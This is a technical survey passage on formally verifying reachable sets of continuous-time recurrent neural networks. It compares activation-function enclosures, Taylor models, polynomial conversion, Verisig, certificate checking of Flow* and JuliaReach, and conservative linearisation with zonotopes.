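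An interval that contains zero needs more care. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares how two verifiers for feed-forward networks, CROWN and DeepZ, construct the bounds. CROWN draws a line from each end point of the curve, tangent to the curve on the other side of zero. DeepZ avoids the search for tangents by taking the smaller of the two slopes at the end points, λ, and drawing a line of that slope through each end point. The enclosure is sound because the curve's slope is at least λ throughout the interval, so tanh(x) − λx increases from one end to the other.

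The interval [−2, 2] is a natural test because the decay term confines both neurons of the two-neuron network to it. On this interval, CROWN bounds tanh with the lines 0.5816x ± 0.199. DeepZ uses the slope of tanh at the end points, 0.0707, so its lines are 0.0707x ± 0.823 and its band is about four times as thick. On [−0.1, 0.1], which is 20 times narrower, CROWN's band shrinks to ±0.000083, about 2,400 times thinner than on [−2, 2].

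When the two lines are parallel, the enclosure fits directly into a zonotope. On [−0.11, 0.11], which contains all the states that the two-neuron network reaches from its starting square, the first equation becomes

u₁′ = −u₁ − 1.994u₂ + e, with |e| ≤ 0.00023.

This is a linear equation with a small unknown disturbance. Each such replacement adds a generator to the zonotope.

Lines can also bound an activation function's derivative, for methods that need bounds on the Jacobian. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's derivative is concave between −1.317 and 1.317, so a chord bounds it from below and a tangent from above. Outside that range the derivative is convex and the two bounds are reversed.

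### Where the Taylor series stops converging

A polynomial of higher degree can follow the bend in the curve, and the Taylor polynomial is the usual choice. Around zero,

tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − 17x⁷/315 + …

The Taylor series of tanh around 0 is very accurate on the starting square, where the cubic x − x³/3 is within 0.0000014 of tanh and each further term is about 250 times smaller than the one before. At x = 2, however, the terms are 2, −2.67, 4.27 and −6.91, and they keep growing. The partial sums are 2, −0.67, 3.6 and −3.31, while tanh(2) is 0.964.

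A power series converges inside a circle in the complex plane, centered on the point of expansion and reaching to the function's nearest singularity, and diverges outside it. On the imaginary axis, tanh(iy) = i·tan(y) becomes infinite at y = ±π/2. The series of tanh around 0 therefore converges only for |x| < π/2 ≈ 1.571, although the function is smooth on the whole real line. The sigmoid has the denominator 1 + e^(−x), which is zero at x = ±iπ, so its series around 0 converges only for |x| < π.

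Around another centre m the radius is larger, √(m² + π²/4) for tanh and √(m² + π²) for the sigmoid. The radius is therefore smallest at 0, where the curve is steepest. The weights of a neural ODE can reduce it further, because they multiply the input of the activation function. The poles of tanh(wz) nearest 0 are at ±iπ/(2w), so a weight of 5 reduces the radius around 0 to about 0.31.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) derived a limit on verification from this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. Suppose a tool replaces the activation function on [m − w, m + w] with its Taylor polynomial of degree N at m. If w exceeds the distance d from m to the nearest pole, the true error grows roughly like (w/d)^N. A sound error bound has to grow with it, so raising the degree makes the enclosure worse.

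A tool can still use Taylor polynomials on a wide set by splitting the set. For example, the expansions of tanh at −1 and 1 converge on the left and right halves of [−2, 2], respectively. But the tool must then track each piece separately, and halving every neuron's interval gives 2ⁿ pieces for n neurons. The convergence limit therefore matters most for sets that start wide, or that start narrow but widen under the enclosure method.

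### Bernstein polynomials

A polynomial enclosure doesn't have to use the Taylor polynomial. Any polynomial will do if it comes with an interval that bounds its error. The Bernstein polynomial of degree k uses the values of the function f at k + 1 equally spaced points of the interval [a, b]:

p(x) = Σᵢ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)^(k−i),  with t = (x − a)/(b − a) and i = 0, …, k.

Here C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. The weights on the values of f are nonnegative and add up to 1, so p(x) is a weighted average of those values and stays within the function's range. For tanh on [−2, 2] with k = 4, the sample points are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and p(x) = 0.622x − 0.035x³, with a largest error of 0.185.

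The tool must also prove an error bound. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which describes a tool for systems with neural-network controllers, divides the interval into m cells, measures the error at the centre of each, takes the largest value and adds L(b − a)/m, where L is the largest slope of the activation function. The added term covers the gaps between the samples, because every point is within half a cell of a centre, and over that distance the function and its Bernstein polynomial, which is never steeper than L, can each change by at most L(b − a)/(2m). With 1,000 cells, the bound for the example is about 0.189. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) bounds the error of quadratic polynomials in a similar way, using the slope limits 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh.

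*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) fitted one Bernstein polynomial to an entire controller network. This requires a grid of sample points over all inputs, so a polynomial of degree 4 in each of ten inputs needs 5¹⁰ samples, nearly ten million. *POLAR* (2021) applies the polynomials to one neuron at a time, where five samples are enough, and passes the result through the network layer by layer.

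A polynomial with a larger approximation error can give a smaller final set, because the neuron's input is usually uncertain and the polynomial's slope scales that uncertainty. Near zero, a polynomial with slope 1 leaves an input error of ±0.1 unchanged, while one with slope 0.622 reduces it to ±0.062. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives less overestimation after substitution.

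### Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes

Bernstein polynomials converge slowly. In the example, their error of 0.185 is only slightly smaller than the 0.199 of CROWN's straight lines. Chebyshev interpolation also samples the function across the whole interval, but it places the points more densely towards the ends and makes the polynomial pass through the sampled values. For tanh on [−2, 2] with degree 4, the points are 0, ±1.176 and ±1.902, and the polynomial is 0.826x − 0.089x³, whose largest error is 0.061.

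| Enclosure of tanh on [−2, 2] | Polynomial | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, degree 4 | x − 0.333x³ | 1.63 |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ) | 0.0707x | 0.823 |
| Tangents from the end points (CROWN) | 0.5816x | 0.199 |
| Bernstein, degree 4 | 0.622x − 0.035x³ | 0.185 |
| Chebyshev, degree 4 | 0.826x − 0.089x³ | 0.061 |

All the polynomials lack even powers because tanh is odd. Xie and Alanwar report errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]. This is the same problem after rescaling, but the sigmoid errors are half as large. As the degree increases from 4 to 32, the Chebyshev error falls from 0.031 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹, the Bernstein error falls from 0.092 to 0.019, and the Taylor error rises from 0.82 to 700.

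Chebyshev polynomials avoid the limit at π/2 because their convergence depends on an ellipse stretched around the interval instead of a circle around its centre. The ellipse can be as thin as necessary to keep the poles outside. On an interval of half-width w with poles at distance d directly above and below its centre, the error shrinks with each degree by a factor of about

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

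For tanh on [−2, 2], ρ is 2.06, so each additional degree roughly halves the error. Widening the interval brings ρ closer to 1, but it always stays above 1, so a high enough degree works for any finite width. The degree needed grows roughly in proportion to the width.

Xie and Alanwar combine these polynomials with polynomial zonotopes. A polynomial zonotope is like a zonotope but also allows powers and products of the coefficients, so it can be curved. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. To pass such a set through tanh, the method finds an interval that contains the neuron's input, computes the Chebyshev polynomial on that interval and a proven error bound r, substitutes the set into the polynomial, and adds the interval [−r, r]. The substitution is exact because a polynomial of a polynomial zonotope is again a polynomial zonotope. The error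 interval is unavoidable because the graph of the sigmoid over an interval is not a polynomial zonotope of any degree.

Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials, keeping the rest of the method the same. For random layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one for inputs within 0.5 of the centre, 3.1 times for inputs within 2 and 13 times for inputs within 4. The benefit was smaller for complete control systems. On published benchmarks with their usual starting sets, the two methods agreed to eight significant digits. In one benchmark, a neural network steadies a cart on a spring. When they enlarged its starting set, the Taylor version with a sigmoid controller failed at 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version at 102 times. With a tanh controller, the corresponding figures were 108 and 181 times.

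In several other systems, the Chebyshev method could handle starting sets only 7 to 22 per cent wider than the Taylor method could. Xie and Alanwar attribute this small difference to the wrapping effect. Their method stores the error terms as a box at every step, and the growth of that box ends the calculation before the quality of the polynomial matters much. The gap looked larger in their first runs, before they gave the Taylor method equally careful error bounds. Their guarantees apply to a discrete-time version of each system, so a proof about the differential equation would also need a bound on the integration error.

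### Conversion to a polynomial system

A change of variables can also remove tanh from the equations entirely. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation*, give a general procedure that replaces each non-polynomial term with a new variable, uses the chain rule to find that variable's rate of change, and repeats until only polynomials remain. One round is enough for a tanh neuron, since y = tanh(u) gives y′ = (1 − y²)u′. Gonzalez, Defourneau and colleagues (2022), in *Realization Theory Of Recurrent Neural ODEs Using Polynomial System Embeddings*, apply the idea to recurrent neural ODEs whose activation functions can be replaced in this way, including the sigmoid, for which y′ = y(1 − y)u′.

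The two-neuron network becomes

u₁′ = −u₁ − 2y₂
u₂′ = −u₂ + 2y₁
y₁′ = (1 − y₁²)(−u₁ − 2y₂)
y₂′ = (1 − y₂²)(−u₂ + 2y₁).

The conversion is exact, so tools for polynomial systems can analyze the network without bounds on tanh. But it doubles the number of state variables, here from two to four, as it does for any CTRNN that uses every neuron's activation. Some methods accept only quadratic equations, and making these cubic equations quadratic would require still more variables. Well-chosen substitutions can reduce the number of variables. *Discovering Polynomial and Quadratic Structure in Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) first obtains four variables for a model with one sigmoid neuron, then finds a quadratic system with two.

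The starting set causes a more serious problem. In the four-dimensional system, the square of starting states becomes a curved surface on which y₁ = tanh(u₁) and y₂ = tanh(u₂). Liu and colleagues require the new starting set to contain the whole image of the old one, and any simple shape that contains this surface also contains points off it. For instance, a box allows u₁ = 0.1 together with y₁ = −tanh(0.1), which can never occur in the network.

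Such mismatches do not fade. The derivative of artanh(y), the inverse of tanh, is y′/(1 − y²), which here equals u′. The difference c = artanh(y) − u therefore stays constant along every trajectory. A spurious starting point behaves like a state of a different network, with biases c₁ and c₂ inside its activation functions:

u₁′ = −u₁ − 2 tanh(u₂ + c₂),  u₂′ = −u₂ + 2 tanh(u₁ + c₁).

If the starting set is the box, c₁ and c₂ can both be −0.2, in which case the network settles near u₁ = 0.24 and u₂ = 0.08. Even a perfect reachability tool would then report values of u₁ up to at least 0.24 for all later times, although every true trajectory converges to the origin.

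A starting set that relates y to u avoids most of this. CROWN's lines give y = 0.9975u ± 0.000083 for each neuron, and the four-dimensional set with this constraint is a zonotope. The mismatches are then below 0.00018, and the false resting states lie within about 0.0003 of the origin. A tool must still preserve the relation between y and u at every later step, because any slack that a re-enclosure adds also persists. Starting from a single point avoids the problem initially. *Dissipative quadratizations of polynomial ODE systems* (2023) gives an example in which the new variable y = x₁² starts at 0.01 because x₁ starts at 0.1.

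### Verisig's artificial time

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use the same property of the sigmoid in another way. Their tool checks physical systems in which a feed-forward network reads the state at regular intervals and sets the controls. To compute σ(x), they define g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time unrelated to the clock of the physical system. Then

g′ = x·g(1 − g),  g(0) = 0.5,  g(1) = σ(x).

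A tool for differential equations can thus evaluate the neuron by following g from t = 0 to t = 1. For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881. For tanh, the equation is g′ = x(1 − g²), and g starts at 0.

Verisig turns each layer of the network into one mode of a hybrid system, which switches between sets of differential equations. The neurons in a layer run in parallel for one unit of artificial time, while the state of the physical system stays fixed. The results then become the inputs of the next layer, and g is reset to 0.5 for every neuron. With N neurons per layer, the model needs 2N main variables because each neuron stores both g and its input x. Verisig passes this model to Flow*, a tool based on Taylor models.

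In the polynomial conversion, y evolves with u in real time and has to start on the curve y = tanh(u). Verisig starts every neuron at exactly 0.5 whatever its input, so there is no starting curve to enclose, and the relation between x and g develops during the calculation. But this method only suits networks that act at discrete times. A CTRNN applies its activation functions continuously, so its clock can't be stopped to calculate them. Verisig's equation could still serve as a first phase that computes a tight enclosure of the starting curve for the polynomial conversion.

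Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on a standard control task in which an underpowered car must gather momentum to climb a hill. They used a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and divided the car's starting positions into 13 intervals. For 12 of these, they proved that the car reaches the top with the required score of 90. Each proof took 8 to 24 minutes. The proof failed for the last interval, and a simulation started from that interval's end point scored only 88.

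Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) point out in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that the amount of computation grows with the size of the network, because every neuron adds dimensions. Verisig's successor, Verisig 2.0, passes Taylor models directly through the layers. Goubault and Putot went back to zonotopes in *RINO* (2022) and computed tanh and the sigmoid from the exponential function. On most of their benchmarks, their sets were about as tight as those of Verisig 2.0, and the calculation was at least ten times faster.

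### ReLU

ReLU, max(0, x), is exactly linear on any interval that does not have zero in its interior, so a tool needs no approximation there. On other intervals, the kink at zero rules out a Taylor polynomial at that point. It also rules out both uses of differential equations above, because a ReLU neuron satisfies no smooth differential equation like those for σ and tanh. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for using Bernstein polynomials, which require only a continuous function.

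ReLU is also convex, so its error bound is simpler than tanh's and requires no sampling. The Bernstein polynomial p of a convex function never lies below the function, and for ReLU the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). On [−1, 1] with degree 2, p(x) = (1 + x)²/4 and p(0) = 1/4, so ReLU lies within 1/8 of p(x) − 1/8. In one benchmark, this construction let POLAR-Express compute tighter sets than POLAR in 1.8 seconds, while POLAR took 7.1 seconds.

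Alternatively, a tool can split the set at the kink and treat both halves exactly. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and in continuous time the tool also has to detect when trajectories cross from one region to another. But within each region, a ReLU network of the CTRNN form is a linear system, for which reachability methods can control the wrapping effect. A tanh network can't be divided into a finite number of regions where it is exactly linear.

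## Taylor models

The lines and polynomials of the previous section enclose the activation function. A reachability tool also has to integrate the differential equation over time for all starting states at once. Taylor models do this by approximating the trajectories with a polynomial in the starting state and time, and adding an interval that bounds the approximation error.

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models in the 1990s. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) mentions applications from solar system dynamics to beam physics. In *Flow* (2013), Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan applied Taylor models to systems that switch between several sets of differential equations, using the C++ tool Flow*. JuliaReach, a collection of reachability software in the Julia language, and the C++ library Ariadne also use Taylor models.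 In *TERA* (2026), Iraky and Sogokon present a Python tool, which also uses them and enclosed the solutions of a seven-variable model of biochemical reactions across 20 units of time in 13 seconds.

### Polynomial plus interval

A tool first describes the starting set by variables that run from −1 to 1. For the two-neuron network these are a and b, with u₁(0) = 0.1a and u₂(0) = 0.1b. The Taylor model of neuron i is then

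uᵢ(t) = pᵢ(a, b, t) + eᵢ,  with eᵢ in the interval Iᵢ.

Both neurons share the variables a and b, so the Taylor model, unlike a box, records which values of u₁ occur together with which values of u₂.

Taylor models can be added, multiplied and integrated much like ordinary polynomials. The product of p + e and q + d is pq + pd + qe + ed. The tool keeps pq as the new polynomial and bounds the other three terms by an interval. The degree of pq is the sum of the degrees of p and q, so the tool also truncates the polynomial by moving terms above a chosen order into the interval. Ariadne also moves terms with small coefficients into the interval, and *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes this step as essential to the method's efficiency.

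### One integration step

The solution of u′ = f(u) satisfies an integral equation, u(t) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u(s)) ds. The right-hand side defines the Picard operator, which turns any candidate trajectory g into a new one:

P(g)(t) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds.

The true solution is the only function that P leaves unchanged. A Taylor-model tool uses P first to find the polynomial and then to prove the error bound:

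1. Start with the constant trajectory g(t) = u(0) and apply P repeatedly, without terms above the chosen order. Each application adds the next power of t.
2. Guess an error interval I.
3. Apply P to the polynomial plus I, and bound the difference between the result and the polynomial. If the bound lies inside I, the enclosure is valid for the whole step.
4. If the bound does not fit, change the interval, the step size or the order and try again.
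5. Insert the end time into the polynomial and use the result as the starting set of the next step.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem makes the test in item 3 a proof. If P maps the set of all continuous functions inside the tube p + I into itself, then one of these functions is a fixed point of P, and that fixed point is the solution. The guess need not be close. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) works through the equation x′ = x² with starting values from 1 to 1.25 and a step of 1/8. The guessed error is ±0.125, and P returns an error between −0.047 and 0.082.

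For the two-neuron network, take a step of length 0.1, with powers of t up to 2 and only linear terms in a and b. All states during this step lie between −0.11 and 0.11, where tanh(x) differs from x by at most 0.00045. With x in place of tanh(x), two applications of P give

p₁ = 0.1a − 0.1(a + 2b)t + 0.1(2b − 1.5a)t²
p₂ = 0.1b + 0.1(2a − b)t − 0.1(2a + 1.5b)t².

Now suppose that the error of each neuron is at most ε. Three amounts enter the check, and they are the same for both neurons:

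- A third application of P would add the term 0.1(11a + 2b)t³/6 to p₁ and a term of the same maximum size to p₂. It is at most 0.00022.
- The replacement of tanh(x) by x contributes at most 2 × 0.00045 × 0.1 = 0.00009.
- The assumed error itself passes through the right-hand side, with weight 1 from the decay term and weight 2 from the other neuron. Over the step this gives 3 × 0.1 × ε = 0.3ε.

The step is valid if 0.00031 + 0.3ε is at most ε. A guess of ε = 0.0003 fails because it gives 0.0004. A guess of 0.0005 gives 0.00046 and passes. Since the solution lies in both the tube and its image, 0.00046 is also a valid bound. Repeating the calculation lowers the bound to 0.00044.

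At t = 0.1 the Taylor model is

u₁ = 0.0885a − 0.018b ± 0.00046
u₂ = 0.018a + 0.0885b ± 0.00046.

This set is the starting square turned by 11.5 degrees and shrunk by almost 10 per cent, plus a thin margin. The exact linear flow at the origin would turn the square by 11.46 degrees and shrink it by 9.5 per cent. An upright box around the same set has half-width 0.107, so a method that stores only boxes would begin the second step with a larger square than the first.

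### Where the precision goes

Changing the step size or the order shows which source of error matters most. The table gives the smallest error bound that passes the check for the first step.

| Step size | Powers of t up to | Smallest error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.00044 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00009 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.00015 |

With a step of 0.4, the third amount becomes 1.2ε, which exceeds ε, so no small error interval can pass. In general, the step has to be shorter than about 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A tool therefore has to take small steps for networks with large weights, even if the trajectories move slowly.

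In the last row of the table, tanh causes nearly all of the error. The cubic x − x³/3 is far more accurate on this interval, but it does not help a model that is linear in a and b, because inserting p₂ into the cube produces terms such as b³ and ab², which again have to be included in the interval. To benefit from the cubic, the tool must keep all terms up to degree 3 in the starting state, which means 10 coefficients instead of 3 for each power of t. In a neural ODE with several layers, the interval from one layer also passes through the weights of the next, and a neuron whose incoming weights have absolute values summing to 5 can make it five times as wide.

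Over many steps, the interval is a bigger problem than the truncated terms, because it is a box and suffers from the wrapping effect. Suppose the tool carries the first step's error forward as an interval. The second step must satisfy ε ≥ old error + new error + 0.3ε, so each step divides the old error by 0.7. After nine more steps, at t = 1, the first step's error of 0.00046 has grown about 25-fold to 0.011, whereas the network itself would have shrunk it by a factor of 2.5. The true set then has an upright half-width of only 0.049. Smaller steps reduce the growth to about 15-fold at best, since the check adds the absolute sizes of all influences and so doesn't account for the decay term reducing the error.

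### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Preconditioning avoids most of this growth by measuring the error in coordinates that turn and shrink with the set. The tool splits the Taylor model into two parts. The right model maps the original variables a and b to new variables z₁ and z₂, and the left model gives the state during the current step as a function of z₁, z₂ and time. The integration step uses only the left model, which begins each step as a simple set with no accumulated error.

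After the first step of the example, the new coordinates are

u₁ = 0.0885z₁ − 0.018z₂,  u₂ = 0.018z₁ + 0.0885z₂.

In these coordinates, z₁ = a and z₂ = b up to an error of ±0.006. The tool wraps the error box once, when it converts the box to these coordinates. After that, the error stays at 0.6 per cent of the square's half-side, which the flow shrinks to 0.037 by t = 1, so the first step contributes about 0.0002 to the final error instead of 0.011. Every later step adds an error in the same way, but none of these errors grows.

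The two-neuron network suits this choice of coordinates because its flow is almost a pure rotation with shrinking. If a flow pulls all directions towards a single line, the coordinate axes become nearly parallel, and converting even a small box gives a large error. Tools can then use perpendicular axes that follow only the dominant direction, although this causes some wrapping in the other directions.

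Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial to cover the interval, so the next step starts with no interval. In the example, multiplying all coefficients by 1.006 gives a square that contains the old square and its error margin. Iraky and Sogokon use a version that Berz and Makino introduced and Florian Bünger later refined. Shrink wrapping also works badly on flat sets. If a rectangle has half-widths 0.1 and 0.0001 and the error is 0.0005, a single scaling factor has to be 6 to cover the error in the thin direction, which also makes the long side six times as long.

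In an early comparison, Chen and colleagues ran Flow*, which uses Taylor models, and the interval-based tool VNODE-LP on ten problems with two to nine variables. VNODE-LP often failed on the full starting sets, so they split these into small pieces for it. It still failed or took more than an hour on four problems, while Flow* finished all ten within 15 minutes each. Where both tools succeeded, their final sets had similar widths.

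### What the polynomials cost

A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) coefficients, and a Taylor model needs one polynomial for each state. With k = 4, that is 126 coefficients per state for a network with 5 neurons and 1,820 for one with 12. Including time as a variable raises these numbers to 210 and 2,380. Multiplying two full polynomials with 1,820 coefficients each takes about 3.3 million products before truncation, because every coefficient of one is multiplied by every coefficient of the other.

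JuliaReach uses two orders to keep these numbers down. Its Taylor models are polynomials in time, of order n_T, whose coefficients are polynomials in the starting state, of order n_Q. For n neurons, each state has (n_T + 1) · C(n + n_Q, n_Q) coefficients. With n_T = 5 and n_Q = 1, this is 36 for 5 neurons and 78 for 12. The low order in the starting state is adequate if the starting set is narrow. Tanh differs from its tangent by at most 0.385w² at a distance w from the point of contact, which is 0.00004 for w = 0.01 but almost 0.1 for w = 0.5.

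Preconditioning also has a drawback. *Technical Report* (2020), a paper on monitoring temporal properties, explains that Flow* stores the solution for each step as a composition of two Taylor models. Before a user can plot the sets or test whether they meet an unsafe set, the software must insert one polynomial into the other, which can take a lot of computation. The intersection test also requires bounding the range of a polynomial. For this test, JuliaReach by default encloses the Taylor model in a zonotope. In the conversion that Schilling and colleagues describe, the linear terms become generators without loss, and a box covers the nonlinear terms and the error interval.

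Chen's thesis, *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (2015), reported that Flow* could efficiently handle some examples with more than 10 variables. Sankaranarayanan and Chen (2016) then split larger systems into parts, reduced the accumulation of error, and tested the approach on problems with 7 to 30 dimensions. Splitting works best when the parts influence each other weakly. A fully connected recurrent network has no obvious place to split, because every neuron receives input from every other.

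### Why Flow* and JuliaReach behave differently

The two tools check their error intervals with the same operator but search for a valid step in different ways. A Flow* user sets the largest acceptable error interval and a range of step sizes. The tool tries the longest step first and halves it until the image under P fits into that interval. If the step falls below the lower limit, Flow* stops and prompts the user to allow smaller steps, a wider interval or a higher order. It can instead keep the step size fixed and adapt the order separately for each state. The 2013 version could not adapt both at once. On all 11 test problems with switching dynamics, Chen and colleagues found adaptive orders faster than adaptive steps. One problem took 61 seconds with adaptive orders, 117 seconds with adaptive steps and 567 seconds with fixed settings.

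JuliaReach first computes an ordinary Taylor series without an error bound, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual comparison of verification tools. It sets the time step from the size of the series' last two coefficients. A second calculation, with intervals as coefficients, gives an initial error bound, which JuliaReach checks with the Picard operator. If the check fails, JuliaReach enlarges the error interval or shortens the step. The user sets a tolerance instead of an interval, and the tool can tighten this tolerance automatically when a step fails.

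Such settings can matter more than the choice of tool. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that different choices of step size, order and other internal parameters in their own tool lead to vastly different running times and errors. In a comparison of neural ODE tools, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran Flow* on the fixed-point attractor benchmark, which has five states, with order 8 on the shortest time horizon and orders 20 and 30 on the longer ones. A full polynomial in five states and time has 3,003 coefficients at order 8 and nearly two million at order 30. They ran JuliaReach with n_T = 5 and n_Q = 1, which gives 36 coefficients. Tools discard many small coefficients, so the real difference was probably smaller. Flow* timed out on this benchmark, but because its settings were so much more demanding, the timeout is weak evidence against Taylor models in general.

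The two tools also received the network in different forms. JuliaReach accepts equations with weight matrices, whereas Flow* needs a separate formula for every state. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the example of a neural ODE with two states and five hidden tanh neurons. Written out, its two equations contain ten tanh terms, only five of them distinct. With n states and N hidden neurons, the formulas contain nN tanh terms, and a tool that does not detect the repetition has to enclose each distinct term n times in every step. CTRNNs have similar repetition because each neuron's activation can appear in the equations of all the others.

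That comparison used JuliaReach's TMJets21a algorithm, with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, for all the nonlinear neural ODEs and a different JuliaReach solver, with default settings, for the linear ones. Flow* also has a separate method for linear equations, introduced in version 1.2 (2015), so its success on linear neural ODEs is weak evidence of how well its Taylor models work on nonlinear ones.

According to the JuliaReach documentation, the algorithm TMJets21a runs the procedure validated_integ, while the related algorithm TMJets21b runs validated_integ2. The difference became important in 2026, when researchers found an error in validated_integ2.

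### Proof checking

A Taylor-model enclosure is reliable only if the software that computes it is correct. Each floating-point operation rounds its result, so the tool must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it rounds in the wrong direction or bounds a truncated term incorrectly, it can leave out reachable states while still presenting the set as a guaranteed enclosure.

In November 2026, Qian and Platzer presented a way to check the results independently of the tools. The tool exports a certificate containing the Taylor models, sets and coordinate changes used in every step. A separate program checks that P maps each tube into itself, that the end of each step lies inside the starting set of the next, and that the whole enclosure satisfies the safety condition. These checks do not depend on how the tool found the polynomials or guessed the intervals.

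The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for statements about differential equations. They rely on a rule about leaving a region, because the logic's axioms include no fixed-point theorem. To show that a trajectory stays strictly inside a tube, it is enough to show this under the assumption that the trajectory has not yet left the tube, including its boundary. If the trajectory did leave, there would be a first moment at which it touched the boundary, and the proof shows that no such moment exists.

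Qian and Platzer prove that this logic is complete for Taylor models in the sense that whenever a sequence of Taylor models passes the Picard test with some margin, the logic contains a proof that the enclosure is correct. The theorem does not cover enclosures that are correct but fail the test. It also applies only to differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides and rational coefficients, which excludes tanh and sigmoid networks in their usual form.

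Converting the network to a polynomial system, as in the previous section, offers a way around this restriction. Polynomial inequalities cannot describe the converted network's exact starting set, but they can describe the slightly larger set between two straight lines. A certificate for the larger set would also apply to the network if a separate proof showed that tanh lies between the lines. Nobody has yet published such a certificate, and Qian and Platzer's test problems include no neural network.

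One checker was built in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, and a faster one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The test problems came from the annual tool comparison and were oscillators and chemical reactions with two to seven variables. They yielded 17 certificates.

| Tool | Certificates | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Flow* | 4 | 0 | 4 |
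| JuliaReach | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The Lean checker took between 16 seconds and about half an hour for each of the accepted certificates, the longest of which had 134,888 steps. KeYmaera X was much slower and could not finish even one step of most certificates in a reasonable time. The Lean checker runs as a compiled program, which makes it faster but requires its users to trust Lean's compiler as well.

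A rejected certificate does not prove that the enclosure is wrong, because a set can contain all trajectories without passing the Picard test. But eight of the nine rejected certificates failed the test at the first step, which led Qian and Platzer to look for definite errors. They found one in each tool, on the equation x′ = x², whose exact solution is x₀/(1 − x₀t).

For Flow*, they used starting values between 0.875 and 1.125, order 2 and a single step of 1/1024. Flow* returned an upper bound that was too low by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. When they set a limit just below the true maximum, Flow* reported the system as safe, although the trajectory from 1.125 exceeds that limit. For JuliaReach, they called validated_integ2 directly, with the starting value 1 and a loose tolerance of 0.001. After five steps, the enclosure at t = 1/8 missed the exact value 8/7 by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the software gave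 no warning.

Errors of this size change a verdict only if the system comes extremely close to the unsafe set, and the two examples use lower orders than most applications. But even small errors violate the tools' guarantee, and two examples do not show how large the errors can become on other systems. The JuliaReach example is only indirect evidence about the published results on neural ODEs, because TMJets21a runs validated_integ, not the procedure with the demonstrated error. No one has checked those results with a certificate. Flow* no longer takes part in the annual comparison. The latest edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), lists six tools, including JuliaReach and Ariadne.

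## Linearisation with zonotopes

Whereas a Taylor model approximates the trajectories by polynomials, conservative linearisation replaces the network's differential equation with a linear one, whose reachable sets are easy to compute with zonotopes. It treats everything the linear system leaves out as an unknown but bounded disturbance. The version in use today goes back to *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) and is now part of CORA (Continuous Reachability Analyzer), a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. NNV, a verification tool for neural networks from Vanderbilt University, and its neural-ODE extension NNVODE call CORA whenever the differential equation is nonlinear.

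### One step

Near a point c, the Taylor expansion of the right-hand side f gives

u′ = f(c) + A(u − c) + L(t),

where A is the Jacobian at c and L(t) stands for all the higher-order terms. If L were zero, the state after a step of length h would be a linear function of the state before it, plus a constant. The matrix of that function is the matrix exponential e^(Ah) = I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + … Zonotopes survive linear maps without loss, so multiplying every generator by e^(Ah) moves the whole set forward.

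The difficulty is that L depends on where the states are, and where the states are depends on L. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in *Manual v2026*, describe how CORA deals with this:

1. Linearise the network at a point near the middle of the set.
2. Guess a bound on L.
3. Compute the reachable set of the linear system with the guessed bound as a disturbance, for the end of the step and for all times during it.
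4. Bound L over that set. If the result exceeds the guess, enlarge the guess and return to item 3.
5. If the result fits, use it in place of the guess, which gives a tighter set, and start the next step from there.

To cover the times within a step, the tool takes the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step. It then enlarges the hull a little, because trajectories curve between the two sets.

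The best linearisation point is the centre of the set over the whole step, as proved in the 2008 paper, but that centre is not known in advance. Althoff and colleagues therefore start from the centre of the current set and move half a step along the flow.

### The remainder of a recurrent network

By Taylor's theorem, L is exactly the Lagrange remainder, which for neuron i is ½(u − c)ᵀHᵢ(ξ)(u − c). Here Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of that neuron's equation, and ξ is some point between c and u. Since ξ is unknown, the tool takes the largest absolute value of each second derivative over the whole set. It also replaces each difference uⱼ − cⱼ by its largest possible size rⱼ, the sum of the absolute values of the generators' jth entries.

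For a CTRNN most of these second derivatives are zero. Each activation function depends on only one neuron, so Hᵢ has entries only on its diagonal, and without biases the bound becomes

|Lᵢ| ≤ ½ Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| · max|tanh″(uⱼ)| · rⱼ².

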